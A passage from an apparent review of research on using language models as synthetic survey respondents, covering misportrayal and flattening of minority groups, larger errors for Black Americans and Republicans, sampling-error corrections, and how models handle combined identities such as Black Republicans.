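Wang and colleagues measured the variety among each set of 100 answers in four ways: how many words and phrases were rare in the other answers, two measures of how far apart the answers were in meaning, and how many points on the five-point scale they covered. All four models gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure and for almost every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. The scale measure is the least reliable of the four, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

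For example, in answers about being non-binary, the models often described the same difficulty, that other people ignore one's pronouns. The human answers were more complicated. One participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

This test does not show that flattening is worse for minorities, because nearly every group was affected, but other work suggests that it sometimes is. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT consistently portrayed racial minorities as more homogeneous than White Americans, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites another study that found text about minority identities to be more predictable. Flattening in general is well documented, including in a very large study cited by *Distribution-First Population Simulation*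 (2026), where simulated people varied less than the real people they were based on for 154 of 164 outcomes.

### Names, temperature and other personas

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce these problems. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because text is more likely to include its author's name than the author's race. For Black men and women, names often moved the models' answers closer to those of real group members, though not for Black men on Llama-2. The improvement was smaller for White men and women. Names cannot signal impaired vision or a non-binary identity, so this method cannot be used for two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

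To increase variety, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At 1.4 (the default is 1.0), GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had begun to produce nonsense. Its answers still varied less than people's on the other three measures.

Some researchers name identities in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. For this use, Wang and colleagues compared demographic prompts with prompts that specified a personality type, a political leaning, an astrological sign or a short invented biography. On every model, at least one of these alternatives produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic prompts. The biographies produced the widest range on three of the four models, partly because the models repeated details from them.

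The researchers prefer these alternatives because demographic prompts can essentialize identity, that is, treat it as a fixed, inborn trait that determines how a person thinks. When GPT-4 was asked to comment on a friend's post as a Black woman, its answers included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while as a White man it wrote "Hey buddy". *Personas Are Not People* (2026) goes further and traces flattening to treating identity as a fixed attribute of a persona. Real people behave differently in different situations, so on this view adding more detail to a persona cannot solve the problem.

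### Stereotyped words and narrow self-descriptions

The wording and format of a persona prompt can also make answers more or less stereotyped. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. It signaled each identity with a surname and title, a plain description or a list of attributes, and combined each of these with three formats: a direct instruction, a third-person description, and a short interview in which the persona states its identity.

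The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. For each group, the researchers counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for that group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). They also measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between answers for the same group. Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the lowest diversity, while male personas were among the most diverse. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did worse than those of other ethnic groups. Typical marked words were "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for several non-White groups and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas. Some models switched to Spanish for Hispanic personas, although every prompt was in English.

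Names and the interview format reduced the number of marked words in all five models. The study had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so it can show that some simulated groups are less varied than others, but it can't show how far each is from reality. Stereotyped descriptions of a group did not always come with poor estimates of its opinions. On questions from the same Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, the most accurate model had a smaller average error for Black personas (0.12 on a scale where random answers scored 0.25) than for White ones (0.15 to 0.16). Names did not improve this model's estimates, but the interview format combined with an explicit description cut the average error from 0.14 to 0.12. The survey test did not cover non-binary or Middle Eastern people, two of the groups with the least varied self-descriptions.

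### Tests on newer models

More recent studies confirm that flattening persists in newer models, at least in open ones. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire, then compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. Coverage, the share of real people whose answers were similar to those of at least one simulated person, ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models. The model with the lowest coverage gave very varied answers, but most of them were unlike those of any real person, so more variety is not always an improvement.

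Adding more personas barely raised coverage, and extra training in role-play lowered it. For one Llama model, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after training on characters from fiction. But the researchers built the personas by combining attributes at random, so some of the mismatch may reflect a different mix of people. The models also judged moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions, but the researchers had human answers only for personality. They did not compare minority groups with others.

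Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, tried to restore variety with real biographies. They gave three small models the life events of 100 respondents to a long-running British survey, and trained a separate add-on to the model for each simulated person. Compared with a fixed demographic profile, this reduced the gap between simulated and human variety within groups by 25% to 37%. Prompts that told the model to avoid stereotypes widened the gap on two of the three models. Randomly chosen life events produced a third to a half of the full method's improvement, so some of the added variety came from having extra detail of any kind. Most of the gap remained with the full method, which partly supports the claim that richer personas cannot remove flattening.

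The evidence on misportrayal in newer models is less direct. *Unequal Voices* (2025), which includes the recent Qwen3.5, found that models made identity central far more often when writing about queer characters than about other characters. In simulated medical visits, for instance, queer patients mostly discussed sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had more varied complaints. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants called ChatGPT's portrayals of non-binary people stereotypical, condescending and written from the viewpoint of people who are not transgender. These results fit the idea that models repeat outsiders' descriptions, but unlike the 2023 test, neither study compares the models' text with outsiders' imitations.

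Portrayals can also be too positive. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to write social media posts as people with disabilities. Between 96% and nearly 100% of these posts were positive, whereas 53% of 1,250 real Reddit posts by people with disabilities were negative. The real posts often mentioned pain, doctors and money, while the generated posts tended to use words such as "grateful" and "journey". The real posts probably overstate how negative people with disabilities are in general, because people may go to these forums mainly when they need help, and one forum was about depression. The models' cheerful tone could come from inspirational stories by outsiders or from post-training meant to prevent offensive output. Training on more text by people with disabilities would help with the first cause but might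 do little about the second.

Newer work also casts doubt on the reassuring result for toxicity, which came from only three messages. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on 7,210 texts that people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of the minority groups named in the profile, most of all for offensiveness. This happened only in models with post-training. The study shows that a demographic label can make an estimate worse, but it did not collect outsiders' imitations, so it does not show that outsiders' views are the reason.

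### The objection to speaking for others

Wang and colleagues also object on moral grounds to using a model to answer for a group, because it records the group's supposed views without involving its members. This continues a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalized groups, often at those groups' expense. Relatives and caretakers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for accommodations and less stigma went unheard. Some researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who do not move through the world as blind people do.

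This objection applies even when the estimate is accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts the share of blind residents who support a new bus route. Those residents still have had no chance to say that the question ignores the real problem, or to hold the planners to account. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism" and argues that the people affected must be able to correct a model's account of them. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports Agnew and colleagues' finding that proposals to replace participants with models conflict with the values of representation and inclusion.

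Models have made accurate estimates in practice. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, and checked the estimates against ratings by at least 50 members of each group. For all three groups, a single model estimate had a smaller error than a single person's guess about the group. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging the ratings of three to five women. But people did better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. The researchers also asked only for an average, so they did not test whether models capture disagreement within a group. They say that some decisions need the participation of those affected, however good the estimate is.

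The moral objection could also rule out ordinary polls, in which about a thousand people stand in for millions whom nobody asked. But a poll rests on answers from members of the public, who can surprise the pollster, so the objection is strongest when a model replaces a consultation that would otherwise have taken place. Its strength also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues point out that being non-binary is what qualifies someone to say what it is like to be non-binary, whereas identity only influences a person's view of immigration or of a rude comment.

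### Would a pilot or supplement be acceptable?

Wang and colleagues accept that synthetic respondents may be justified when they supplement people rather than replace them, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when taking part could distress people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) likewise recommends simulations for refining a study's design and spotting risks, but not for replacing participants.

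Saving money is a good reason to pilot a survey on language models if the pilot only looks for faults such as confusing wording, because the answers don't need to represent a group. But a pilot that finds no faults is weak evidence that the questions suit a minority group. A survey that assumes all non-binary people use "they" might pass a test on models that make the same assumption, even though real participants would notice the mistake. The savings are also largest for groups that are hard to recruit, so researchers are most tempted to skip the later human study for these groups, even though the pilot is least informative about them.

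The argument from distress is most persuasive for tasks such as labeling abusive messages, where each additional human rating exposes someone to abuse. Accurate estimates of group averages, like those Amin and colleagues obtained, would make some of that exposure unnecessary. However, Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic prompts worsened estimates for minorities most when the task was rating offensiveness, so researchers would still need some human ratings from each group to check the model. A researcher who decides on a group's behalf that a task is too upsetting is also speaking for its members. Describing the task and letting people decline would leave that decision to them.

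## Which groups are misestimated most

Misportrayal and flattening affected White Americans as well as marginalized groups, so neither shows that models estimate minorities' views less accurately than other people's. To test that claim, researchers must compare a model's error for each group with its error for everyone else. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that do this often find larger errors for Black Americans and for people with low incomes or little education. But in US political surveys, some of the largest errors are for Republicans, who are neither rare nor marginalized.

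### A test across ten surveys

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest of these tests, covering seven topics: health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. It used persona prompts to have three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. It then compared the models' answers with those groups' real answers in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada.

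Across all questions, the models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Rarity can't explain the whole pattern among these disadvantaged groups, because low-income people make up a substantial part of any national survey.

The models made groups too similar on some topics and too different on others, and they rarely showed correctly which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services and other lived experiences, they erased real differences between groups. This kind of error mainly affects the group furthest from the average. Suppose 10% of high earners and 40% of low earners have trouble getting a doctor's appointment, and a model estimates 15% for both. The estimate is off by 5 points for high earners and 25 for low earners, whose answers matter more to anyone planning clinics.

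Ratto also found that the models' group-specific answers were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average answer.

### Why the survey average is hard to beat

The survey-average baseline predicts the same result for every group. If 60% of all respondents favor a policy, it predicts 60% for women, for Black adults and for retirees. Its advantage is that the 60% comes from people who answered the same question in the same survey. A model has to estimate both the overall level of support and how far each group departs from it, and an error in the overall level can affect its estimate for every group.

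The average also includes the group's own answers. It mixes the group's response distribution with everyone else's, in proportion to their numbers, so:

baseline error for a group = (1 − group's share of respondents) × distance between the group and everyone else

If women are half of the respondents and differ from men by 10 points, the baseline misses women's answers by 5 points. It misses by 9.5 points for a group that makes up 5% of respondents and differs from everyone else by 10. The baseline is therefore hardest to beat for large groups and for groups whose opinions are close to the average.

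*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) calculates how many members of a group a pollster would have to interview to estimate the group's views as accurately as the overall survey result does. On 36 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US academic survey, the overall result was as accurate as 36 interviews per group, across 20 demographic and political groups. For party groups in a set of newer polls, it was only as accurate as 11 interviews, as one would expect if parties differ from the public more than most demographic groups do.

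These samples are small. When opinion is evenly divided, a poll of 36 people has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a poll of 11 people has one of about 15. The baseline is hard for a model to match because it uses human answers that the model has not seen, but it would be too imprecise for a pollster.

If a model does worse than the baseline, someone who already has the overall survey result would do better to use it for every group than to replace it with the model's persona answers. Those answers may still contain some information about the groups. People who use a model because they have no survey don't have an overall result to use instead.

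A study by the participant platform Prolific suggests that persona prompts can also be less accurate than a baseline that uses no human answers. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating 996 people from demographic personas produced roughly three times the error of asking the model once for the whole response distribution. Having each persona state probabilities instead of choosing one answer cut the error by 35% to 48%, so part of the error in the studies below may come from making each synthetic respondent pick a single answer. Prolific earns money by supplying human participants, but the study's result agrees with the earlier comparisons of methods by Meister, Ahnert and their colleagues.

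### Black adults in polls by Pew and Verasight

Chapekis and colleagues found especially large errors for Black adults and Republicans in Pew's September 2026 experiment. They gave models profile information to create "digital twins", synthetic respondents that each stand in for one real person, and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

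The way Pew collected the answers may have contributed to this. Pew drew one answer per respondent, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that this can make an attitude that is common in a group look nearly unanimous. Suppose 70% of people who share a profile hold an opinion. If the model gives each of their twins the most likely answer, all of the twins will hold that opinion. The model's estimate of the share may have been correct, with the error introduced by the sampling.

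Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published more detailed figures for individual groups. It benefits commercially if synthetic respondents perform badly, although it did publish its prompts. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, wrote a persona for each of 1,500 US adults Verasight had surveyed in June 2025, listing their age, gender, race, education, income, location, ideology and party. Morris asked several OpenAI models how each person would most likely answer a question about whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president.

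The best model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated that 60% of the public disapproved, compared with 55% in the real survey. For Black adults, it estimated 85% when the real figure was 70%, an error of 15 points rather than 5. Its error was 20 points for people of "other" races, 10 for people aged 30 to 44, 8 for young adults and 4 for Hispanic adults, which is about the same as for the public as a whole.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap for Black adults. A representative sample of 1,500 would include roughly 180 of them, so the margin of error would be about 7 points, less than half the model's error. Sampling error is a bigger concern for the largest errors in the report. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites errors of up to 30 points for smaller groups. With only 10 real respondents in a group, the margin of error is about 31 points, so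 even a perfect model could appear to be off by that much.

Verasight's two figures for the average subgroup error do not match. Morris gives 8 points, averaged over the racial and age groups on the Trump question. The company's next report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), puts the average error in that earlier result at more than 10 points, without explaining the change or listing the groups. The 8-point figure is better documented. Both figures concern presidential approval, which is an easy question for a model that knows each person's party. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules, the model put overall support at 59%, when the real figure was 28%.

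Newer models and more information did not solve the problem. Morris and colleagues tried GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. They also added records of whether each person had voted and, in one version, the person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. Subgroup errors were still larger than overall errors, which reached 11.3 points on immigration with the fullest prompts. For its fourth study, Verasight built the strongest system it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this system could recover overall opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions but still failed for subgroups.

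### Republicans and rarer respondents

The other large errors in Pew's experiment were for Republicans, and these are hard to explain by group size. Republicans made up 27% of the 17,673 respondents in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026). The researchers asked a range of models to answer 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US academic survey, for each respondent. They then compared real and simulated support for each policy.

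The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in all 31 sets of model results. It ranged from 19 to 34 points for Republicans and from 8 to 21 for Democrats. Recent models did not consistently do better. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 33 points for Republicans and 20 for Democrats, while GPT-5 mini's were 19 and 11. With 4,804 Republican respondents, sampling error could account for only about a point of these differences.

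Overall accuracy can hide larger errors within groups. GPT-3.5's estimates of support among all respondents were off by an average of 10 points. Its average errors were 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans, or about 21 points weighted by group size. The overall error was only half as large because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out.

The finding about Republicans depends on how one scores the models. Shor and colleagues also placed each person on a left-right scale based on their 30 answers, and compared the real and simulated positions. By this measure, Republicans had smaller errors than Democrats in 18 of 27 sets of results. A model can misjudge how many Republicans support particular policies and still place individual Republicans fairly well on the scale, because mistakes on different policies can offset each other.

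The draft also claims that models do much worse for rarer types of people, such as Black Republicans. It reports figures for combinations of race and party only for GPT-3.5, and those figures only partly support the claim.

| Average error in points (number of respondents) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16.5 (4,652) | 16.5 (3,803) | 29.0 (4,156) |
| Black | 20.8 (1,682) | 18.9 (514) | 26.9 (121) |

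Black Republicans were by far the rarest of these groups, but the model's average error for them was slightly smaller than for White Republicans. The error was much larger for Republicans of either race than for Democrats. It was larger for Black respondents than for White respondents by 4.3 points among Democrats and 2.4 points among independents. However, GPT-3.5 identified the majority's position on only 15 of the 30 policies for Black Republicans, compared with 25 for White Republicans. When a group is closely divided, a modest error is enough to get the majority's position wrong, and with 121 Black Republican respondents, the survey itself may sometimes get it wrong.

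Party also mattered when *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a question about vaccine safety, party identification was the only characteristic associated with larger errors in all three models. On a second question, all three had their largest errors for people aged 56 and over, a group that the much older models in Santurkar's study also matched poorly. After accounting for other characteristics, the study found no clear effect of sex, family income or religious group in any model. That differs from Ratto's result for low-income people, but two questions are not much to compare with ten surveys.

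### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that models consistently disadvantage the same groups. They describe a "machine bias" in which the group a model estimates best varies arbitrarily by model and topic. If they are right, a study that tests one model on a few questions may find larger or smaller errors for minorities largely by chance.

A comparison of models from the United States and China shows how much the favored group can vary. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, simulated 2,457 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, using personas that included party, ideology, race, religion and other characteristics. One question asked whether the law should permit abortion always, never or under certain conditions. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the real person's.

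| Correct answers on abortion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 53% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3 | 59% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 35% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3 were much more accurate for Democrats, while Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o were much more accurate for Republicans. Each pair includes one Chinese and one American model, so the split does not follow the developers' nationality. GPT-4o did worse for Democrats than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Each party had more than 800 respondents, so sampling error cannot explain gaps this large.

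On a question from China, the errors were more closely related to social disadvantage. The researchers sampled 2,000 people from a large online survey and asked whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 matched the answers of 11% to 14% of low-income respondents, below the 25% expected from guessing. They matched 42% to 57% of middle-income respondents. Low-income people were not a small group, as they made up 44% of the sample.

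When the prompt specified a low income, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer 99.89% of the time, whatever else the persona contained. That answer happened to be common, so the model matched 55% of low-income respondents and seemed to be the exception. On a question where its answer was less common, the same behavior could look like severe bias against the poor. Qi and colleagues note that all the models tended to give one answer for nearly everyone in a group, which would help explain why the favored group changes so easily.

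Ratto's results support machine bias in one respect, since different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. But the study also found lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups across all questions combined. These findings are compatible. Suppose a model is less accurate for low-income people on 60 questions out of 100 and more accurate for them on the other 40. The average over all 100 questions may show a pattern that isn't visible in any five of them. The Shor and Qi results for Republicans could be compatible for the same reason, since one covers 30 policies and the other shows how much the answer can vary on a single question.

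Machine bias therefore describes individual questions well, but it is a doubtful explanation of the overall pattern. If the favored group changed at random, errors for different groups should become more alike as researchers add questions and models, but in the broadest test they did not. The pattern does have exceptions, such as the most accurate model in the study by Lutz and colleagues, which had smaller errors for Black personas than for White ones. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), which reviewed 19 reports on differences between subgroups, concludes only that accuracy varies by demographic group, country and culture, and that small groups need separate evaluation.

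### How small samples exaggerate the gap

Sampling error in the human surveys, the source of the noise floor, accounts for some of the apparent disadvantage of small groups. If p is the group's true share for an answer and n is the number of people surveyed, then on average:

observed error² = model's error² + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose a model is exactly 8 points off for two groups, each evenly split on the question. The observed error will be about 8.2 points for the first group if it has 1,000 respondents, and about 10.7 for the second if it has 50. The model is equally accurate for both groups but appears 2.5 points worse for the smaller one. With 20 respondents, the observed error would be almost 14 points.

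Sampling error matters most when researchers divide a survey into many small groups. The three-model study, for example, found that errors on the vaccine question fell as education rose, but its least educated group contained only 21 people. Rare combinations such as Black Republicans need correction for sampling error more than any other groups discussed here. Leaving small groups out avoids the problem but can hide real errors in a model's estimates. *Necessary for What?* examined only the group differences that its survey data could support, which excluded many comparisons involving small groups and combinations of attributes.

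The order of information in the prompt also makes estimates uncertain. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same information about 200 people in 100 random orders. Depending on the policy, the highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points. A difference of 2 or 3 points between groups could therefore disappear or reverse if the researcher listed race before party instead of after it.

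After allowing for these problems, the best-supported finding about a racial minority is that models make larger errors for Black Americans, though the evidence comes only from the United States. Pew and Verasight both found this, and Verasight's 15-point error is much larger than sampling error would explain. Fewer studies cover people with low incomes or little education, but they span more topics and include groups large enough to make sampling error a less likely explanation. The claim that accuracy falls as a group becomes rarer has much weaker support. GPT-3.5's average error was no larger for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, and errors were large for Republicans as a whole, even though they are a large group.

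## People who belong to several groups at once

The finding about Black Republicans rests on one old model and 121 people. Samples that small are normal for groups defined by two or more characteristics. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used seven characteristics in Pew's surveys to define 31 single groups, such as Black adults or Republicans, 405 pairs, and 1,355 combinations of three. Each added characteristic divides the same respondents into smaller groups, so one round of the panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans.

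A model that has learned little about Black Republicans could still estimate their views by combining what it has learned about Black adults and about Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models do this and found that they mostly answer as if the prompt had named only one of the two identities.

### How identities combine in real people

To judge a model's estimate for a pair, we need to know how identities combine in real people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe each group by its shift, the difference between its response distribution and the population's:

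shift of a group = group's real answers − population's real answers

For high earners in the bills example, the shift is −0.22 for "a lot", +0.03 for "a little" and +0.19 for "not at all". Two identities are additive if the shift for people who hold both equals the sum of the shifts for each identity. Suppose 40% of the public favors a policy, along with 50% of Black adults and 35% of Republicans. The shifts are +10 and −5 points, so the additive estimate for Black Republicans is 45%.

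A group that combines two identities can stand out even when the effects of those identities only add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, than a Hindu man. A Muslim woman is then 5 points away from the Hindu man, further than either identity alone would put her, even though the combination has no effect of its own. Many audits treat such cases as evidence of a combined effect. On artificial data with no combined effects, this rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 out of 738 pairs.

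Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested additivity on pairs of identities shared by at least 100 respondents. For each question, they checked whether a pair's real shift was closer in direction to the sum of the two single shifts or to one of the single shifts. The sum was closer 44.4% of the time. In a simulated population with the same sample sizes, whose identities added up exactly, the sum was closer only 49.3% of the time, because it had to be closer than both single shifts and sampling error often decided close cases. Real opinions are therefore close to perfectly additive.

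Real groups also become more distinctive as identities combine. After correction for sampling error, their average squared distance from the population rises from 0.0082 for one identity to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. This is a 2.5-fold increase in squared distance, or about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance. It can happen even when the effects of each identity simply add together, because adding a second shift usually moves a group further from the average.

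*The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation* reports a similar result from earlier health studies, in which additive effects explained a median of 93% of the differences between combined groups. But such summaries can hide exceptions. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* gives the example of 384 groups of which only one has a strong combined effect. The 100-respondent minimum also excludes a group of thirty Black Republicans, so assuming additivity for the rarest combinations is an extrapolation.

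People may experience their identities jointly even when the effects of those identities on survey answers simply add up. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote in 1989 that the experience of people with several marginalized identities is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their result neither captures nor contradicts her argument, because the result concerns only the shares of people who choose each answer.

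### A contest between one identity and two

The researchers asked eight models to divide 1,000 hypothetical members of each group among the answers to each question. Including tests of other prompts, this produced 21 million simulated distributions. They compared these with the real answers of every subgroup of at least 20 people in 15 rounds of Pew's panel, held between 2017 and 2021. The difference is the model's error:

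error for a group = model's estimate − group's real answers

Like a shift, an error has one number for each answer option, so it has a direction as well as a size. The researchers used these errors to trace which identities had influenced an estimate. If a model distorts Black adults' answers in one way and Republicans' answers in another, its estimate for Black Republicans should contain both errors if it used both identities, and only the corresponding error if it used one.

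Suppose a model's errors on the three options are (+10, −10, 0) points for Black adults and (0, −10, +10) for Republicans. Their sum is (+10, −20, +10). If the model's error for Black Republicans is (+9, −10, +1), it is closer to the error for Black adults than to the sum. The researchers measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the similarity is above 0.99 with the error for Black adults and 0.91 with the sum, so the model's error for Black Republicans mostly follows its error for one of the two groups they belong to.

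With GPT-4o-mini, the error for one identity alone was the better match in 78.4% of these comparisons, and the other seven models ranged from 75% to 81%. With three identities, the sum of all three errors was the best match only 8% to 10% of the time. In the rest, the error for one or two of the identities matched better. The sum would have been the best match 67% of the time if the errors added perfectly, and about 7% of the time by chance if they never added. The observed rate was close to chance, so the third identity had almost no effect.

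### From 78.4% to an index of 0.87

A score of 78.4% is hard to interpret by itself, because the single identity gets two chances to win. To find out what the contest would show if the truth were known, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial errors from GPT-4o-mini's real ones. Some were exact sums and others copied one identity. They added realistic noise, taken from the differences between four repeated runs of the same survey round. One identity won 40.3% of the contests when the errors were really sums, and 84.3% when they were really copies. GPT-4o-mini's score lies most of the way from the first figure to the second:

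(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

On this index, 0 means that a model adds the two identities and 1 means that it uses only one. When the researchers used each model's own noise, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. A model that gave one identity nearly all the weight would score about the same as one that gave it all the weight, so the index does not show that models completely ignore the second identity 87% of the time.

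The comparisons were also very close, with a median similarity to the pair's error of 0.96 for the better single identity and 0.94 for the sum. Even an identity unrelated to the pair scored 0.84. All of a model's errors are somewhat alike because the model also misestimates the population as a whole. Adding two errors counts this shared part twice, but the index still ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 after the researchers removed the duplicate.

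A more direct comparison uses shifts instead of errors, so the same test applies to models and people. On the pairs with at least 100 respondents, the sum fit best 9.3% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 44.4% for real people. Because of noise, even perfect addition would score at most 29.7% for the model and 49.3% for people. The model reached about a third of its maximum, compared with 90% for people. This comparison supports the same conclusion without assuming anything about how errors combine.

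Changing the method made little difference. One identity still dominated 75% to 83% of the time when the researchers sampled one persona at a time or read the answer probabilities. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities or to reason step by step changed its score by less than a point. The same instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 79.7% to 83.1% and 85.5%, respectively, so it relied even more on one identity.

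Memorization could also produce this pattern. Public datasets contain Pew's results for single groups but not for combinations, so a model that reproduced one published result would appear to use only one identity. If that were the cause, the pattern should be most common where the model estimates the single groups most accurately. But the pattern was equally common whether those estimates were accurate or inaccurate.

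Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on personality, anxiety and depression. Only 3.0% of the pairs of identities had a combined effect detectably different from the sum of their individual effects. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, because every persona listed all six characteristics, so the study never compared an identity's effect alone with its effect beside another. If mentioning caste always stopped religion from affecting a model's ratings, the ratings would still look additive. The study also had no human answers to compare the ratings with. It does show that a small sample can easily hide a combined effect. The main test found little sign of one for caste and wealth, but a targeted test that changed only those two characteristics found a combined effect in 12 of the 13 models.

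### Which identity the models lose

Ideally, a model that uses only one of a person's identities would keep the one that matters more for the question. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the identity the model kept was the one whose real members differed more from the population. This was true in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance.

The shortfalls were largest for race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real opinions. The models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real importance warranted and religion 5 points less often, while they kept gender 12.5 points too often. The shortfall for race was 11.4 points even in the survey round about racial issues. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities 19 to 23 points too rarely, White identity 16 points too often, and Protestant and Catholic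 identities 4 to 6 points too often.

Near-random choices by the models explain much of this pattern, so the gaps do not necessarily reflect a bias against minorities. A model that chose at random would keep each identity half the time, so it would lose the most important identities too often and keep the least important ones too often. But another test suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. The researchers checked which single identity's shift the model's estimate for a pair more closely resembled. It was race in only 39% of the pairs that included race, and religion in only 35% of the pairs that included religion, both well below half. The open model that they examined most closely already neglected both before post-training.

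The order of the identities in the prompt explains little of this. When the researchers reversed it, Gemma-2-9B kept the same identity in 76% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 88%.

### Newer models and the cost to accuracy

The researchers ran the two newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on only two of the 15 survey rounds, one about crime and personal worries and the other about science. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions. It estimated single groups more accurately but neglected the second identity about as often, with one identity winning 79.1% of its contests, compared with 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Of the two, only GPT-5.5 neglected race slightly less than the older models did.

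Losing the second identity currently reduces accuracy only slightly, because other errors are much larger. The table shows the average total variation distance between GPT-4o-mini's estimates and the real answers, along with the noise floor, which was estimated by splitting each group's respondents into random halves.

| | One identity | Two identities | Three identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's error | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.269 |
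| Noise floor | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.147 |

The model's error rises with each added identity, but so does the noise floor, which accounts for at least part of the increase. Groups defined by one characteristic typically differ from the population by about 0.04 to 0.09. The model's error for these groups is more than twice that difference, so the overall survey result would be a better estimate of their views than the model's, as Ratto also found.

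When Rennard and Xypolopoulos then combined GPT-4o-mini's estimates for the two single groups, the average error for pairs was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 from asking the model about the pair directly. When they combined the groups' real answers instead, the error fell to 0.062, about what sampling error alone would produce. Most of the model's error for pairs therefore comes from its poor estimates of the single groups. If those estimates keep improving, the loss of the second identity will account for more of the remaining error.

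The result also gives researchers a better option when they have real answers from Black adults and from Republicans but very few from Black Republicans. They can combine those answers by simple addition or with multilevel regression, which Ghitza and Gelman used in *Deep Interactions with MRP* (2013) to estimate voting in small subgroups.

### Are rare combinations the hardest to simulate?

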